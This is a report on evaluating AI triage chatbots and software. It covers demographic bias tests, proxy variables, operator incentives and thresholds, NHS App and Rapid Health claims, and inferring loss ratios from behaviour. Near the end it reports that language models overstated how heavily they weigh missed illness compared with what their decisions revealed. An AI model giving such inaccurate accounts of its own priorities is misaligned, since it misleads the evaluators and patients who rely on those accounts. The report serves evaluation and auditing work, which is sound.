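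Adding almost any phrase to a patient's record changed some of this model's answers. Even a note that the patient spoke English changed 19% of its answers. Comparing records that note the need for an interpreter with records that omit language therefore exaggerates the effect of needing one. Evaluators should instead compare them with records noting that the patient speaks English.

Every test of this kind should also include additions that ought to change the triage level, because a system could get a perfect flip rate by ignoring everything added to the case. Aljohani and colleagues did this by adding findings that should raise the urgency. Their trained model moved every child to a more urgent level when the addition was an active seizure, and 93% of children when it was severe breathing difficulty with low oxygen. Its low flip rate for social details therefore did not come from ignoring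 all additions.

### Details that stand in for race or income

A system that is never given a patient's race can still treat racial groups differently if it relies on details that vary between them. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such details on gpt-4o-mini. Each had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as private insurance and no insurance. For about three-quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different urgency scores. Some details moved the score in the same direction in both versions, as if the model were reacting to the mention of insurance, for example, and not to whether the patient had it.

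The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients at the same urgency level. The model would therefore tend to rate White patients as more urgent than equally urgent Black patients, and a test that changed only the patient's race would not detect this difference.

Some of Zhang's sentences carry medical information, however. In one, the patient left hospital within the past two weeks, which a careful nurse might well take into account. So not every significant difference in the study is a bias. Also, gpt-4o-mini is a small, old model.

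### Bias in the records

Developers often train triage software on past human decisions, so the software can learn any bias in them. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to look for sex bias in triage decisions. They trained a language model to imitate the decisions in records from Bordeaux University Hospital, where they had data on more than 140,000 admissions. Then they swapped the patient's sex and compared the model's predictions.

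The woman's version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the man's to get a less urgent score. In the Boston records, the gap was 2.2 points. When the researchers retrained the model on records that didn't mention sex, the gap disappeared.

Those are small effects, about 11 and 22 patients in every 1,000, and the researchers say they are unlikely to matter for any individual. The method uses only what nurses wrote down, so it cannot show what they did at the bedside. It is useful to operators for checking training data before anyone builds a product on that data.

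In one of the study's controls, the researchers changed only the wording about sex in the nurses' notes. The predictions became more urgent whichever way they swapped it, by a net 10 to 12 points. Sex cannot explain a shift in the same direction for both swaps, so the rewriting itself presumably caused it. The shift was about ten times the size of the gap they were trying to measure. Tests that use software to rewrite cases should therefore include a control version that changes the wording but not the patient.

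### How patients write

Front-door chatbots work mostly from the patient's own words, which can differ between groups by more than a demographic label. In *The Medium Is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical content, by adding typing errors and extra spaces or by making the tone uncertain or dramatic. The four models they tested became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem at home. The changes also affected responses to women's messages more than responses to men's.

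That is a worrying direction for a triage tool, because the people most likely to write this way include those with limited English, little schooling or a lot of anxiety. A test with labels would miss the problem, because patients don't describe themselves as having low health literacy when they fill in a web form.

Operators can run this test on their own system cheaply. They take real or scripted messages, write a tidy version and several untidy versions of each, and have a clinician confirm that the medical facts are the same in all of them. Uncertain language needs the most care. "Sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing" is politeness and should not change the disposition, but "I'm not sure whether my arm went numb" leaves a medical fact unresolved, so the system should ask about the arm.

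### When the answer should change

A flip rate of zero is not always the goal, because a patient's sex or age can change the right advice. Pain low in the abdomen may mean an ectopic pregnancy in a young woman but not in a man. A fever that is harmless in a 30-year-old can be an emergency in a six-week-old baby.

In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews excluded 22 sex-linked cases, such as pregnancy and testicular complaints, from their pairs but kept ordinary abdominal pain. If a model rightly treats some younger women as more urgent because they could be pregnant, those flips offset any flips against women in other cases, and the overall ratio understates the bias.

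Heart attacks are a harder case because men in their fifties have them more often than women of the same age, so a system that estimates probabilities could give a man a higher score for the same symptoms and be statistically right. The counter-argument is that doctors have missed heart attacks in women, so records of past diagnoses exaggerate the difference. This dispute hardly matters for the woman in the script, because tightness at rest that spreads to the jaw, with breathlessness, puts a patient of either sex far above any sensible threshold. Sex could reasonably affect the disposition only when the estimated risk is close to the threshold, so pairs built around clear red flags avoid the problem.

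Before they run the test, evaluators should settle with clinicians which differences in treatment are medically defensible. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep a register that states, for each attribute and decision, which direction of difference is defensible. Aljohani and colleagues say that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the urgency, but that a warning call from an ambulance crew, a recent hospital stay or danger at home sometimes can.

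That division works for an urgency level, but a front-door disposition also includes a plan. A patient with no home or phone can't follow the advice to "rest at home and call if it gets worse," and needs a different plan even if the illness is no more urgent. Evaluators should therefore score urgency and plan separately.

### Harm from too much urgency

Several of these studies found that models sent disadvantaged patients to more urgent care. This can harm patients even if it looks generous, because they may lose a day's wages, get a bill, wait a long time among sick people or undergo an invasive procedure with its own risks. A mental health referral for a gay man who reports stomach pain is also a kind of escalation, but it doesn't get his stomach examined.

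Over-triage also makes a warning less informative. The chatbot in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, raised about five false alarms for every real one when 2% of users had an emergency. If its specificity were only 80% for one group of patients, with the same sensitivity, that group would get about eleven. Comparing only the rates of missed emergencies would not reveal this difference.

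### People who never reach the test

Paired cases start with a message that someone has managed to send, so they miss people who can't send one. Suppose that two groups each have 100 people with an emergency, and that 95 in one group and 70 in the other can complete an online form. A system that catches 90% of the emergencies submitted by each group will find about 86 in the first and 63 in the second, even if its flip rate is zero.

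Age, disability, language, poor eyesight, an old phone or the lack of a private place to type can all stop people from using these tools. There is little evidence so far about the people affected, because the four primary care studies did not compare safety between social groups and the Boston clinic study excluded some of these people.

Operators can measure this gap by comparing the age, language and disability of people who start and finish the form with those of all patients registered at the practice. They can also have testers report the same symptoms online, by phone and at the desk, and record how long each takes to reach a clinician. If the phone queue has grown since the practice introduced the form, the form has made access easier for others but harder for people who cannot use it.

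A front-door chatbot can also improve access for people whom the previous intake process kept out. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) studied 129,400 patients of England's NHS talking therapy services. Referrals rose 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and 6% at comparable services that did not. At the services with the chatbot, referrals rose 29% among people from ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people. User feedback suggested that some people found it easier to describe their problems without talking to a human.

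The chatbot was not assigned to services at random, the company that makes it employed the researchers, and a rise of 179% can come from a small starting number. More referrals also don't guarantee more treatment. Asking for therapy differs from emergency triage because the chatbot's main job was to help people in, and there was little reason to send anyone away. Still, the comparison with similar services makes it unlikely that a general trend explains the whole rise. The study also gives operators a model for their own evaluations, because it looked at who arrived at the service, not only at how the software treated them.

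## What the operator measures, pays for and builds in

The tests so far show how often a triage system makes mistakes and which patients they affect, but not why its designers preferred one kind of mistake to another. To learn that, an evaluator has to read the operator's documents and look for the figures on which payment or contract renewal depends, and for the choices that somebody had to write into the software. These are more useful than a statement of aims, because almost every operator promises the right care, first time.

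An objective can enter in six places:

| Where it enters | Document to request | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training label | Description of the model and its data | What outcome did the developers train it to predict? |
| Threshold | Clinical safety file and change log | At what estimated risk does it escalate, and who chose that figure? |
| Operator's instructions | Configuration settings, or a chatbot's standing instructions | Which rules did the operator add, and can they alter the urgency? |
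| Menu of dispositions | Patient screens and routing table | Which kinds of care can it never recommend, and when does an option disappear? |
| Performance targets | Dashboards and board reports | Would a missed emergency make any figure worse? |
| Payment terms | Contract and price list | Who earns or saves money when a patient stays at home? |

### Thresholds, settings, menus and money

The right threshold depends on whose losses the operator counts. If an unnecessary assessment costs *F* and a missed emergency costs *M*, escalating costs less on average whenever the probability of an emergency is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). Suppose the woman with the tight chest has a 2% chance of a heart attack and an assessment costs £50. If the system misses her heart attack, the operator loses £500, and the woman and the hospital bear the rest. If the operator counts only its own loss, the threshold is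 50/550, or about 9%, and the system tells her to rest. If it counts the whole harm, at say £50,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the same software with the same estimate of her risk escalates.

Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* that NHS 111 may over-triage callers as a precaution when it has little information about them.

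The operator's instructions are harder to find because suppliers describe them inconsistently. Rapid Health is a British company whose Smart Triage software assesses patients' requests and books their appointments. Its *Service Definition* (2026) says that buyers cannot modify the clinical logic and can only set rules that send its results to particular services, appointment types or "capacity pools". But the same document lists "buyer-configurable clinical pathways" among the features, and Suwar's *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (2024) describes the product's decision-making as customisable to a practice's needs. A buyer should therefore ask for the full list of settings and a record of who changed each one.

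A triage system can recommend only the options built into it, however well it judges the case. Health Innovation Network's *Early implementation insights at King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* describes software that patients use on arrival at an emergency department. The software's functions include "redirection", so it can help send patients elsewhere after they have reached the hospital. That may be right for a sore throat, but a system without this option could not wrongly send patients away.

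Rapid Health's *Smart Triage* can also switch off online access automatically when no same-day appointments remain, according to its product page. The company says practices usually have more same-day appointments after a few months, so this may seldom happen. English practices must also keep their forms open during working hours, which limits the feature's use.

Performance targets show what an operator will notice. National planning guidance calls for 95% of appointments made after triage to be available through the NHS App by 2028/29, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. A practice could meet that target even if triage assigned the wrong urgency to all of those patients. Rapid Health's *Smart Triage* listing for public-sector buyers names the measures customers receive, including request numbers, triage outcomes, response times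 and appointment use. None of these measures counts missed emergencies, so a practice would have to find that number in hospital records or incident reports.

Some targets would improve if a service missed more emergencies. Whakarongorau Aotearoa's *Analysis of New Zealand Telehealth Services Emergency Triage Outcomes* (2025) reports that the telehealth operator's emergency triage service diverted about 57% of potential emergency department visits in six months and saved over $8 million in ambulance costs. Many of those diversions were probably right. But a patient wrongly told to stay at home also counts as a diversion, so the diversion rate should appear with the number of diverted patients who later needed hospital care.

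Payment terms can give the same operator a financial reason to encourage some appointments and discourage others. Most of an English practice's income depends on how many patients it has registered, so an extra appointment for a cough takes staff time and brings in little money. But a separate scheme pays practices to review patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. Rapid Health's product page suggests using the software to invite patients for these reviews and promises to "increase revenues".

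### Predicting cost instead of need

The effects of a training label are the hardest to spot, because a model trained on the wrong label can still predict that label accurately. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusual access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, predictions and label. Health systems in the United States used the algorithm to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The system referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

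The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race, and its cost predictions showed little racial bias. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, medical costs went on to average $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But cost measures the care people receive, and people who have trouble getting care cost less than others who are just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

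The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but a better algorithm would not necessarily produce the same rise, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have.

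For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict cost and 26.7% when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions. Predicting illness instead of cost only modestly reduced the highest-risk group's share of all costs, from 16.5% to 12.1%.

Doctors didn't have to follow the score, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

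Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money. The patients in the study were also covered by risk-based contracts, under which a health system typically loses money if its patients cost more than expected. The mistake was using the cost score to rank patients by need.

The algorithm in the study allocated extra support, not urgent care, so the study doesn't show that any chatbot under-triages patients to save money. But developers of triage software also have to choose a label. If they label past callers as urgent only when those callers reached an emergency department, a caller who couldn't get there for lack of transport would enter the training data as non-urgent.

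If an AI triage model is trained on staff decisions, a shortage of appointments can affect how it rates patients. Veeva's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, a register entry for a British study, describes comparing an AI system's decisions with those of practice staff. It says staff triage patients "to make the best use of resources and maintain patient safety". If staff gave someone a routine appointment because the day was full, a model trained on that decision could rate the same symptoms as routine on a quiet day.

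### The NHS App tool

In July 2026, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* announced that an AI triage tool in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all app users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either directs the patient to a GP appointment, pharmacy, emergency department, community service or self-care, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities.

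The NHS App's team has published separate aims for patients and for the NHS. In *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, Clow and Hope (2026) say AI-assisted triage will give people faster access to the right service, while "helping to safely divert and reduce avoidable demand" for the NHS. These aims are compatible when a patient would do as well at a pharmacy. Clow and Hope say 40% of people who go to their GP or an emergency department could be served effectively elsewhere. Even if that is right, the tool has to identify those people before anyone has examined them.

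Clow, the NHS's digital products director, openly gave money as a reason for the tool, saying in March that "the money isn't there" to meet demand in the old ways, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. His statement is evidence of an incentive to divert patients, but not evidence that anyone has set the tool's thresholds to save money.

The first results come from Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* lists several details of the pilot that NHS England had not published.

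| Question about the pilot | Published by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did phone queues get shorter? | 29% fewer people queuing |
| Were patients as satisfied as before? | Yes, but no figure |
| How many patients used the tool? | Nothing |
| Did demand move from the phone to online requests? | Nothing |
| Did the practice's total workload fall? | Nothing |
| How many emergencies did the tool miss? | Nothing |

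A shorter phone queue benefits the people still in it, but it does not show that demand fell. For example, if 100 people used to phone each morning, and now 71 phone and 45 use the app, the queue is 29% shorter but the practice has 16 more requests to handle. *AI tool trialled in Sussex among those accelerated by the NHS*, an announcement from the local health body, NHS Surrey and Sussex, repeats the 29% figure and adds no safety results. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* notes that the figure has not been independently published.

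The projected benefit of £41 billion over ten years is even less informative about triage, because it covers the whole £10 billion technology programme, including note-taking software, a single patient record and better cyber security. NHS England gives no separate figure for the triage tool.

It is also unclear how often a clinician will check the tool's decisions. In May, Clow and Hope wrote that AI-assisted triage would include clinical review. In July, NHS England described a tool that either directs patients to a service or passes their information to clinicians. Both descriptions may be accurate if a clinician approves some decisions before the patient sees them. Anyone assessing the tool should ask whether a clinician approves self-care advice first, because a patient who gets it may have no further contact with the service.

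NHS England could measure missed emergencies during the first year of the rollout. In June 2026, practices received about 105 online clinical requests per 1,000 registered patients. If 200,000 patients used the tool at that monthly rate for a year, and one request in 200 was an emergency, the tool would receive about 1,250 emergencies. Even a quarter of that number would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within three or four percentage points. Sexton and colleagues have already used the method of checking patient contacts against later hospital care, for NHS 111 calls.

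The current independent evaluation is unlikely to supply this number. Shaw and colleagues, who lead it from the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, expect to finish by the end of January 2027. They plan to conduct interviews, hold workshops, review existing research and propose a way to monitor such tools. A separate study of another product, PATCHS, comes closer to measuring what patients need. Its entry in the ISRCTN trials register, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*, describes a test of whether AI triage reduces delays in urgent primary care.

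### Rapid Health's three-day wait

Rapid Health's best-known result, a cut in waiting times from 11 days to 3, comes from an evaluation of one practice, The Groves Medical Centre, between October 2023 and February 2024. Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* (2024) reports that the consultancy Unity Insights carried out the evaluation and that Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional NHS innovation body, paid for it.

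The original claim covers only pre-bookable appointments, those booked for a later day. NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that supports Rapid Health, now presents the figure as the average wait for "an appointment", although it leaves out patients seen on the same day. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports that same-day bookings fell from 62% of patients to 19%, compared with a national average of 44%.

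If same-day patients wait zero days and everyone else has a pre-bookable appointment, these figures imply a smaller improvement:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seen on the same day | 62% | 19% |
| Average wait for everyone else | 11 days | 3 days |
| Average wait for all patients | 4.2 days | 2.4 days |

The average wait for all patients fell by about 42%, not 73%, which is still a good result. But about 43 in every 100 patients moved from a same-day appointment to a wait of around three days. Many of them may have preferred this, since some people ask for a same-day appointment only because they cannot get any other kind. Waiting times don't show whether any of these patients needed to see someone that day, which is the important question.

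During the evaluation, the practice also lengthened GP appointments from 10 to 15 minutes, and it delivered 8% more appointments a day without extra staff. If every appointment was with a GP, total consulting time would have risen by 62%. Doctors may have gained time by no longer sorting requests, or other staff may have seen more of the patients. Either way, the software's effect is hard to separate from that of a wider reorganisation, especially without a comparison practice.

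Accounts of the evaluation also differ. Suwar reports a 32% fall in same-day requests, while Griffiths reports a 69% fall in same-day appointments. Suwar also reports that overall patient satisfaction fell from 93% before the change to 89% after it, but NHS Innovation Accelerator advertises 33% more positive patient feedback. These satisfaction and feedback figures may come from different questions, but a buyer who saw only the advertised figure would expect satisfaction to rise.

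*Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS*, a blog post by the company iatroX, reports that the evaluation found no safety concerns. How reassuring this is depends on how the evaluators looked for problems. One practice would have few emergencies among its online requests in five months, and staff may never hear about a patient who went straight to hospital. The software allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement, so the evaluators would have needed to follow patients' later care to find most of its mistakes. The main findings in the 2024 announcement do not include an under-triage rate.

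Publicity from a second practice has the same emphasis. Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health* reports a shorter morning queue and more than 20,000 processed requests. It also reports that 82% of the appointments made through the software were booked straight after the assessment. Suppliers choose such figures partly because practices ask for them, and practice managers who face queues of angry patients have good reason to ask.

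### Insurers, hospital groups and chatbot companies

An insurer saves money when its members use less care, but a missed heart attack may cost it far more than an early visit would have. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes one insurer's response to a US government agency's public request for information. The insurer said that algorithms were part of "almost every aspect of our business", from care management to "member marketing and retention". It therefore uses algorithms for both medical and commercial purposes, but this is not evidence that commercial aims changed the advice any patient received.

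A hospital group that earns a fee for each visit gains when its chatbot sends patients to its own clinics. Under a risk-based contract, the same group gains when patients stay well enough to avoid hospital. One chatbot may serve patients under both arrangements, so an evaluator should ask whether it can access their insurance details.

Consumer chatbot companies can earn money from subscriptions or advertising, both of which reward frequent use. It isn't obvious which kind of triage error this would encourage, because people may return to a chatbot that reassures them, but frightened people also ask more questions. Advertising carries a more specific risk if a clinic or the maker of a remedy can pay to appear beside an answer about symptoms. The documents to request are the company's rules for advertising in health conversations and the measures it uses to decide whether a new model is better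 than the old one.

| Payer | Gains when | Error this could encourage | Evidence in the studies above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with a fixed budget | Patients use cheaper care | Under-triage | Aim documented, effect on advice not measured |
| Health system under a risk-based contract | Patients cost less than expected | Under-triage | A cost label directed extra support away from sicker Black patients |
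| Insurer | Members claim less | Under-triage, unless delay leads to costlier care | Mixed uses documented, effect on advice not shown |
| Hospital group paid per visit | Patients attend its clinics | Over-triage | Effect on advice not shown |
| Consumer chatbot company | People use the product more, subscribe or see advertising | Unclear | Effect on advice not shown |

None of the chatbot tests described earlier compared the same model under different payment arrangements. The over-triage that many of them found is therefore not evidence of a profit motive. An operator's fear of being blamed for a death would produce the same pattern, and so would training on cautious medical advice. To show that money affects the advice, researchers would need to see the advice change when the incentive changes, or find the incentive written into the system.

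### The case for shorter queues

Throughput is not a bad objective in itself. Long queues do the most harm to the sickest patients, who are at greater risk from delay and may be the least able to keep redialling. A practice that gives its appointments to whoever gets through at 8am is already rationing care by persistence and luck. If software allocated appointments by clinical need instead, patients would benefit as well as the practice.

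Over-triage also takes care away from other people. In the earlier example of 10,000 contacts, the chatbot raised 980 false alarms, and each one used time a clinician could have spent assessing someone who was ill. Raising its specificity from 90% to 95% would free 490 of those assessments.

A simulation of a session at an Indian outpatient department, with six doctors and 368 invented patients, shows how this can happen in a queue (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026, *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*).

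| | In order of arrival | Fixed triage rules | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients seen per hour | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.4 |
| Average wait, critical patients | 36.1 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Average wait, high-urgency patients | 31.8 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 52.2 minutes |
| Average wait, low-urgency patients | 33.8 minutes | 86.0 minutes | 142.4 minutes |

In the simulation, the AI system kept reassessing patients as they waited, and it raised the number rated high-urgency from 36 to about 178. With a fixed number of doctors, every upgrade delays someone else, and once nearly half the queue had high priority, the rating no longer got anyone seen quickly. The researchers count these upgrades as correct, but they built the rate of deterioration into the model, so the simulation can't show how many real patients would need upgrading.

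The same table shows why throughput should not be the only measure. Throughput was about 40 patients an hour under all three methods, yet the average wait for critical patients ranged from less than a minute to more than half an hour.

A public service has to ration care in some way, because demand for free care exceeds what its budget and staff can provide. Without triage software, it would ration care through the phone queue. This argument for the software is convincing when the software reduces false alarms by distinguishing emergencies from other cases more accurately. It is much weaker when the operator has only raised the threshold for an emergency referral, which also reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies. Emergency referrals fall in both cases, so an operator that reports a fall should publish the system's sensitivity before and after the change.

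The savings also have to last. Shaw and colleagues warn that digital systems often produce "false savings", in which an early gain in efficiency causes a loss later. If the app sends a patient to a pharmacist, who sends them back to the GP, the service has paid for two contacts instead of one.

### When capacity changes the urgency rating

Suppose fifteen patients need to be seen today and a practice has twelve appointments left. If the practice rations openly, its software rates all fifteen as "same day" and offers appointments to twelve. It tells the other three that they need care today and where else they can get it. The practice's report shows a shortage of three appointments.

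The software could instead rate three of the patients as "within two days" because the appointments have run out. Those patients would think it was medically safe to wait. The report would show that everyone who needed a same-day appointment got one, so the practice would meet its target and have no evidence that it needs more doctors.

On paper, Rapid Health's design is the open kind. Its clinical logic sets the urgency, the practice decides which appointments match each level, and the company says these settings do not alter the clinical assessment. Closing the online form when appointments run out is more troubling, because people who find it closed get no urgency rating and do not appear in the practice's figures as patients who needed care that day.

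Shaw and colleagues describe a newer group of tools that analyse system capacity together with the patient's request and medical record. Using capacity to choose among appointments that are all soon enough is reasonable. The danger comes from combining it with urgency in a single score, as Gupta and colleagues do. Their priority formula gives urgency a weight of 0.45 and gives a weight of 0.15 to a workload score that favours less busy specialists. A critical rating adds about 0.11 more to the priority score than a high rating does. If the workload score runs from 0 to 1, a high-urgency patient whose specialist is free could be placed ahead of a critical patient whose specialist is busy, if their other scores were the same.

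No urgency rating is purely medical, since a category such as "within five days" already reflects what a service can offer. But urgency can still be separated in practice from the availability of appointments. If ten more appointments became available, the offer to the patient could reasonably change, but the urgency rating should not. Evaluators can test this by sending the system the same case on a full day and an empty one. They can also check the records if the operator stores the urgency rating separately from the appointment offered and logs how many appointments were free at the time.

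## Detecting a misaligned objective from the system's behaviour

Suppose a triage system tells the 58-year-old woman with the tight chest to rest at home, and she is having a heart attack. The system may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have estimated the danger well and still recommended rest because somebody had set its threshold to save appointments. She gets the same advice either way. Better questions or a better model could fix the failure to recognise danger. If the objective is wrong, the threshold has to change, because a more accurate model with the old threshold would still send patients like her home.

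Evaluators can sometimes tell from contracts and settings which problem a system has. But a supplier may refuse to release them, or a chatbot may have picked up priorities in training that no document records. In either case, evaluators have to infer the objective from what the system does.

### From threshold to loss ratio

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency. L(miss) is the loss if the system fails to escalate an emergency, and L(false alarm) is the loss if it escalates someone without one. Right decisions count as zero loss. Keeping the patient at home then has an expected loss of *p* × L(miss), and escalating has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L(false alarm). Escalating is the better choice when

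p × L(miss) > (1 − p) × L(false alarm)

The two sides are equal at the threshold, p*:

p* = L(false alarm) / (L(false alarm) + L(miss))

This is the rule behind the earlier example of the £50 assessment, where the operator's losses determined its threshold. An evaluator who has found the threshold can work backwards to the losses:

L(miss) / L(false alarm) = (1 − threshold) / threshold

An operator that escalates once the chance of an emergency reaches 1% treats a missed emergency as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One that waits until the chance reaches 5% treats it as 19 times as bad.

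### Ability and objective on one curve

The usual way to separate ability from objective is to plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-emergencies that the system escalates. Lowering the system's threshold for escalating catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms, so varying the threshold traces a curve. Better ability lifts the whole curve, while the objective only determines where on the curve the system operates.

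The table gives four points on the curves of two hypothetical systems. (The figures assume that risk scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for emergencies and one for everyone else.)

| False-alarm rate | Emergencies caught by the stronger system | Emergencies caught by the weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 20% |
| 5% | 82% | 44% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 20% | 96% | 75% |

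An evaluator who knows only that a system catches 59% of emergencies can't tell whether it is the stronger system, with a 1% false-alarm rate, or the weaker one, with a 10% rate. If 2% of patients have an emergency, the stronger system catches 59% of them by escalating only patients whose risk is at least 23%, which treats a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm. The weaker system's threshold is about 4%, which treats a miss as about 22 times as bad. Its operator has chosen a much more cautious setting, but the system still misses as many emergencies as the stronger one.

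The stronger system could already catch 90% of emergencies if its operator accepted a 10% false-alarm rate. The weaker one could catch as many only by escalating about 41% of the people who don't need it. An evaluator should therefore ask for sensitivity at several thresholds, or for the risk score of every test case so that they can plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate.

### When the inferred ratio misleads

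The formula assumes above all that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of patients given a 5% risk have an emergency. Suppose a system escalates at a stated risk of 1%, and its supplier advertises a ratio of 99 to 1. If 5% of patients with that stated risk have emergencies, the system's real ratio is 19 to 1. A developer could produce this gap unintentionally by training the model on healthier patients.

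The formula also assumes only two options, but most triage systems can recommend something between emergency care and self-care, such as a doctor's appointment tomorrow. A system that sends nearly everyone to that middle option may look resource-saving if evaluators compare the emergency department with everything else, and over-cautious if they compare self-care with everything else. Evaluators can fit a separate loss for the middle option, but they need more cases.

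Finally, using a single ratio means treating all misses as equally bad. Missing a torn aorta does more harm than missing a kidney infection, so a system might reasonably have a lower threshold for some complaints than for others. It is safer to infer a separate ratio for each main complaint and treat the overall figure as a rough average.

### Ratios inferred from language models

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They gave the patient descriptions to six models, each at three reasoning settings. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation, and for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency room in another. They then found the single probability threshold that best explained each model's decisions and converted it into a loss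 ratio.

All the models ranked the cases well, scoring at least 0.95, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The stronger ones caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The researchers conclude that much of its under-triage reflects an implicit preference against sending people to hospital, not a lack of medical ability.

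That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The 64 emergencies in this analysis are 16 variants of each of the four vignettes behind the original 52%, so the curves show only how well models rank an asthma attack and a case of ketoacidosis. Also, ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels of care, while models in the new test were asked only whether to go to the emergency room now. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had already found that changing the format alone can shift a model's answers by that much.

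When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reported to be behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms. Changing a system's objective moves it along its trade-off curve, so catching more emergencies normally means more false alarms. A gain without that increase suggests that the earlier decisions were below the curve. The researchers did find that, at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed. They suggest that the tool may not have applied any single trade-off consistently. They had no access to its instructions and say that they were not auditing it.

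The study's finding about defaults is better supported, because it compares each model's decisions with the same model's probabilities across 1,248 cases. With no stated priority, the 18 combinations of model and setting weighted safety moderately to strongly, and changing the reasoning setting changed that weighting. An operator that lowers the reasoning setting to cut its computing bill could therefore change how its system trades missed emergencies against false alarms without anyone deciding to.

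Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so these ratios describe decisions relative to the models' own estimates, not to real risk. To address this, the researchers propose choosing the threshold from a sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed. This works as long as the model still ranks patients correctly and the link between its scores and real outcomes stays stable.

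Asking a model how it weighs the two errors is simpler but gives an unreliable answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested four model configurations on four diagnostic tasks, including heart disease and fever in children. The models' stated ratios predicted 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the ratios inferred from their behaviour predicted 61% to 82%. The models generally overstated the weight they gave to missed illness. Putting a probability into the prompt also changed the decisions, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

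Some systems won't state a probability, but an evaluator can still offer them pairs of outcomes and see which they choose. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses this method on simulated ways of running an emergency department, each described by two outcomes. Language models' choices can depend on which option comes first, so the researchers include the order in their statistical model and check whether order alone predicts the choices just as well.

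An inferred ratio also has to be compared with a reference ratio, and doctors don't agree on one. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 25 US physicians and 12 models in 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Eight models' priorities fell within the physicians' range. The other four gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The dilemmas concerned matters such as palliative care, not triage. Still, a ratio isn't misaligned just because one doctor would have chosen a different one. Before anyone runs a test, the operator should therefore state its intended ratio, and clinicians and patients should agree on an acceptable range.

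### What each explanation predicts

Four tests help distinguish weak ability from an objective that favours the operator. The table shows the shifts predicted when the operator wants to save resources. If the operator instead earns a fee per visit, the predicted shifts are reversed.

| Test | If ability is weak | If the objective is to save resources |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases when appointments are plentiful and scarce | The same errors at both times | Lower urgency when appointments are scarce |
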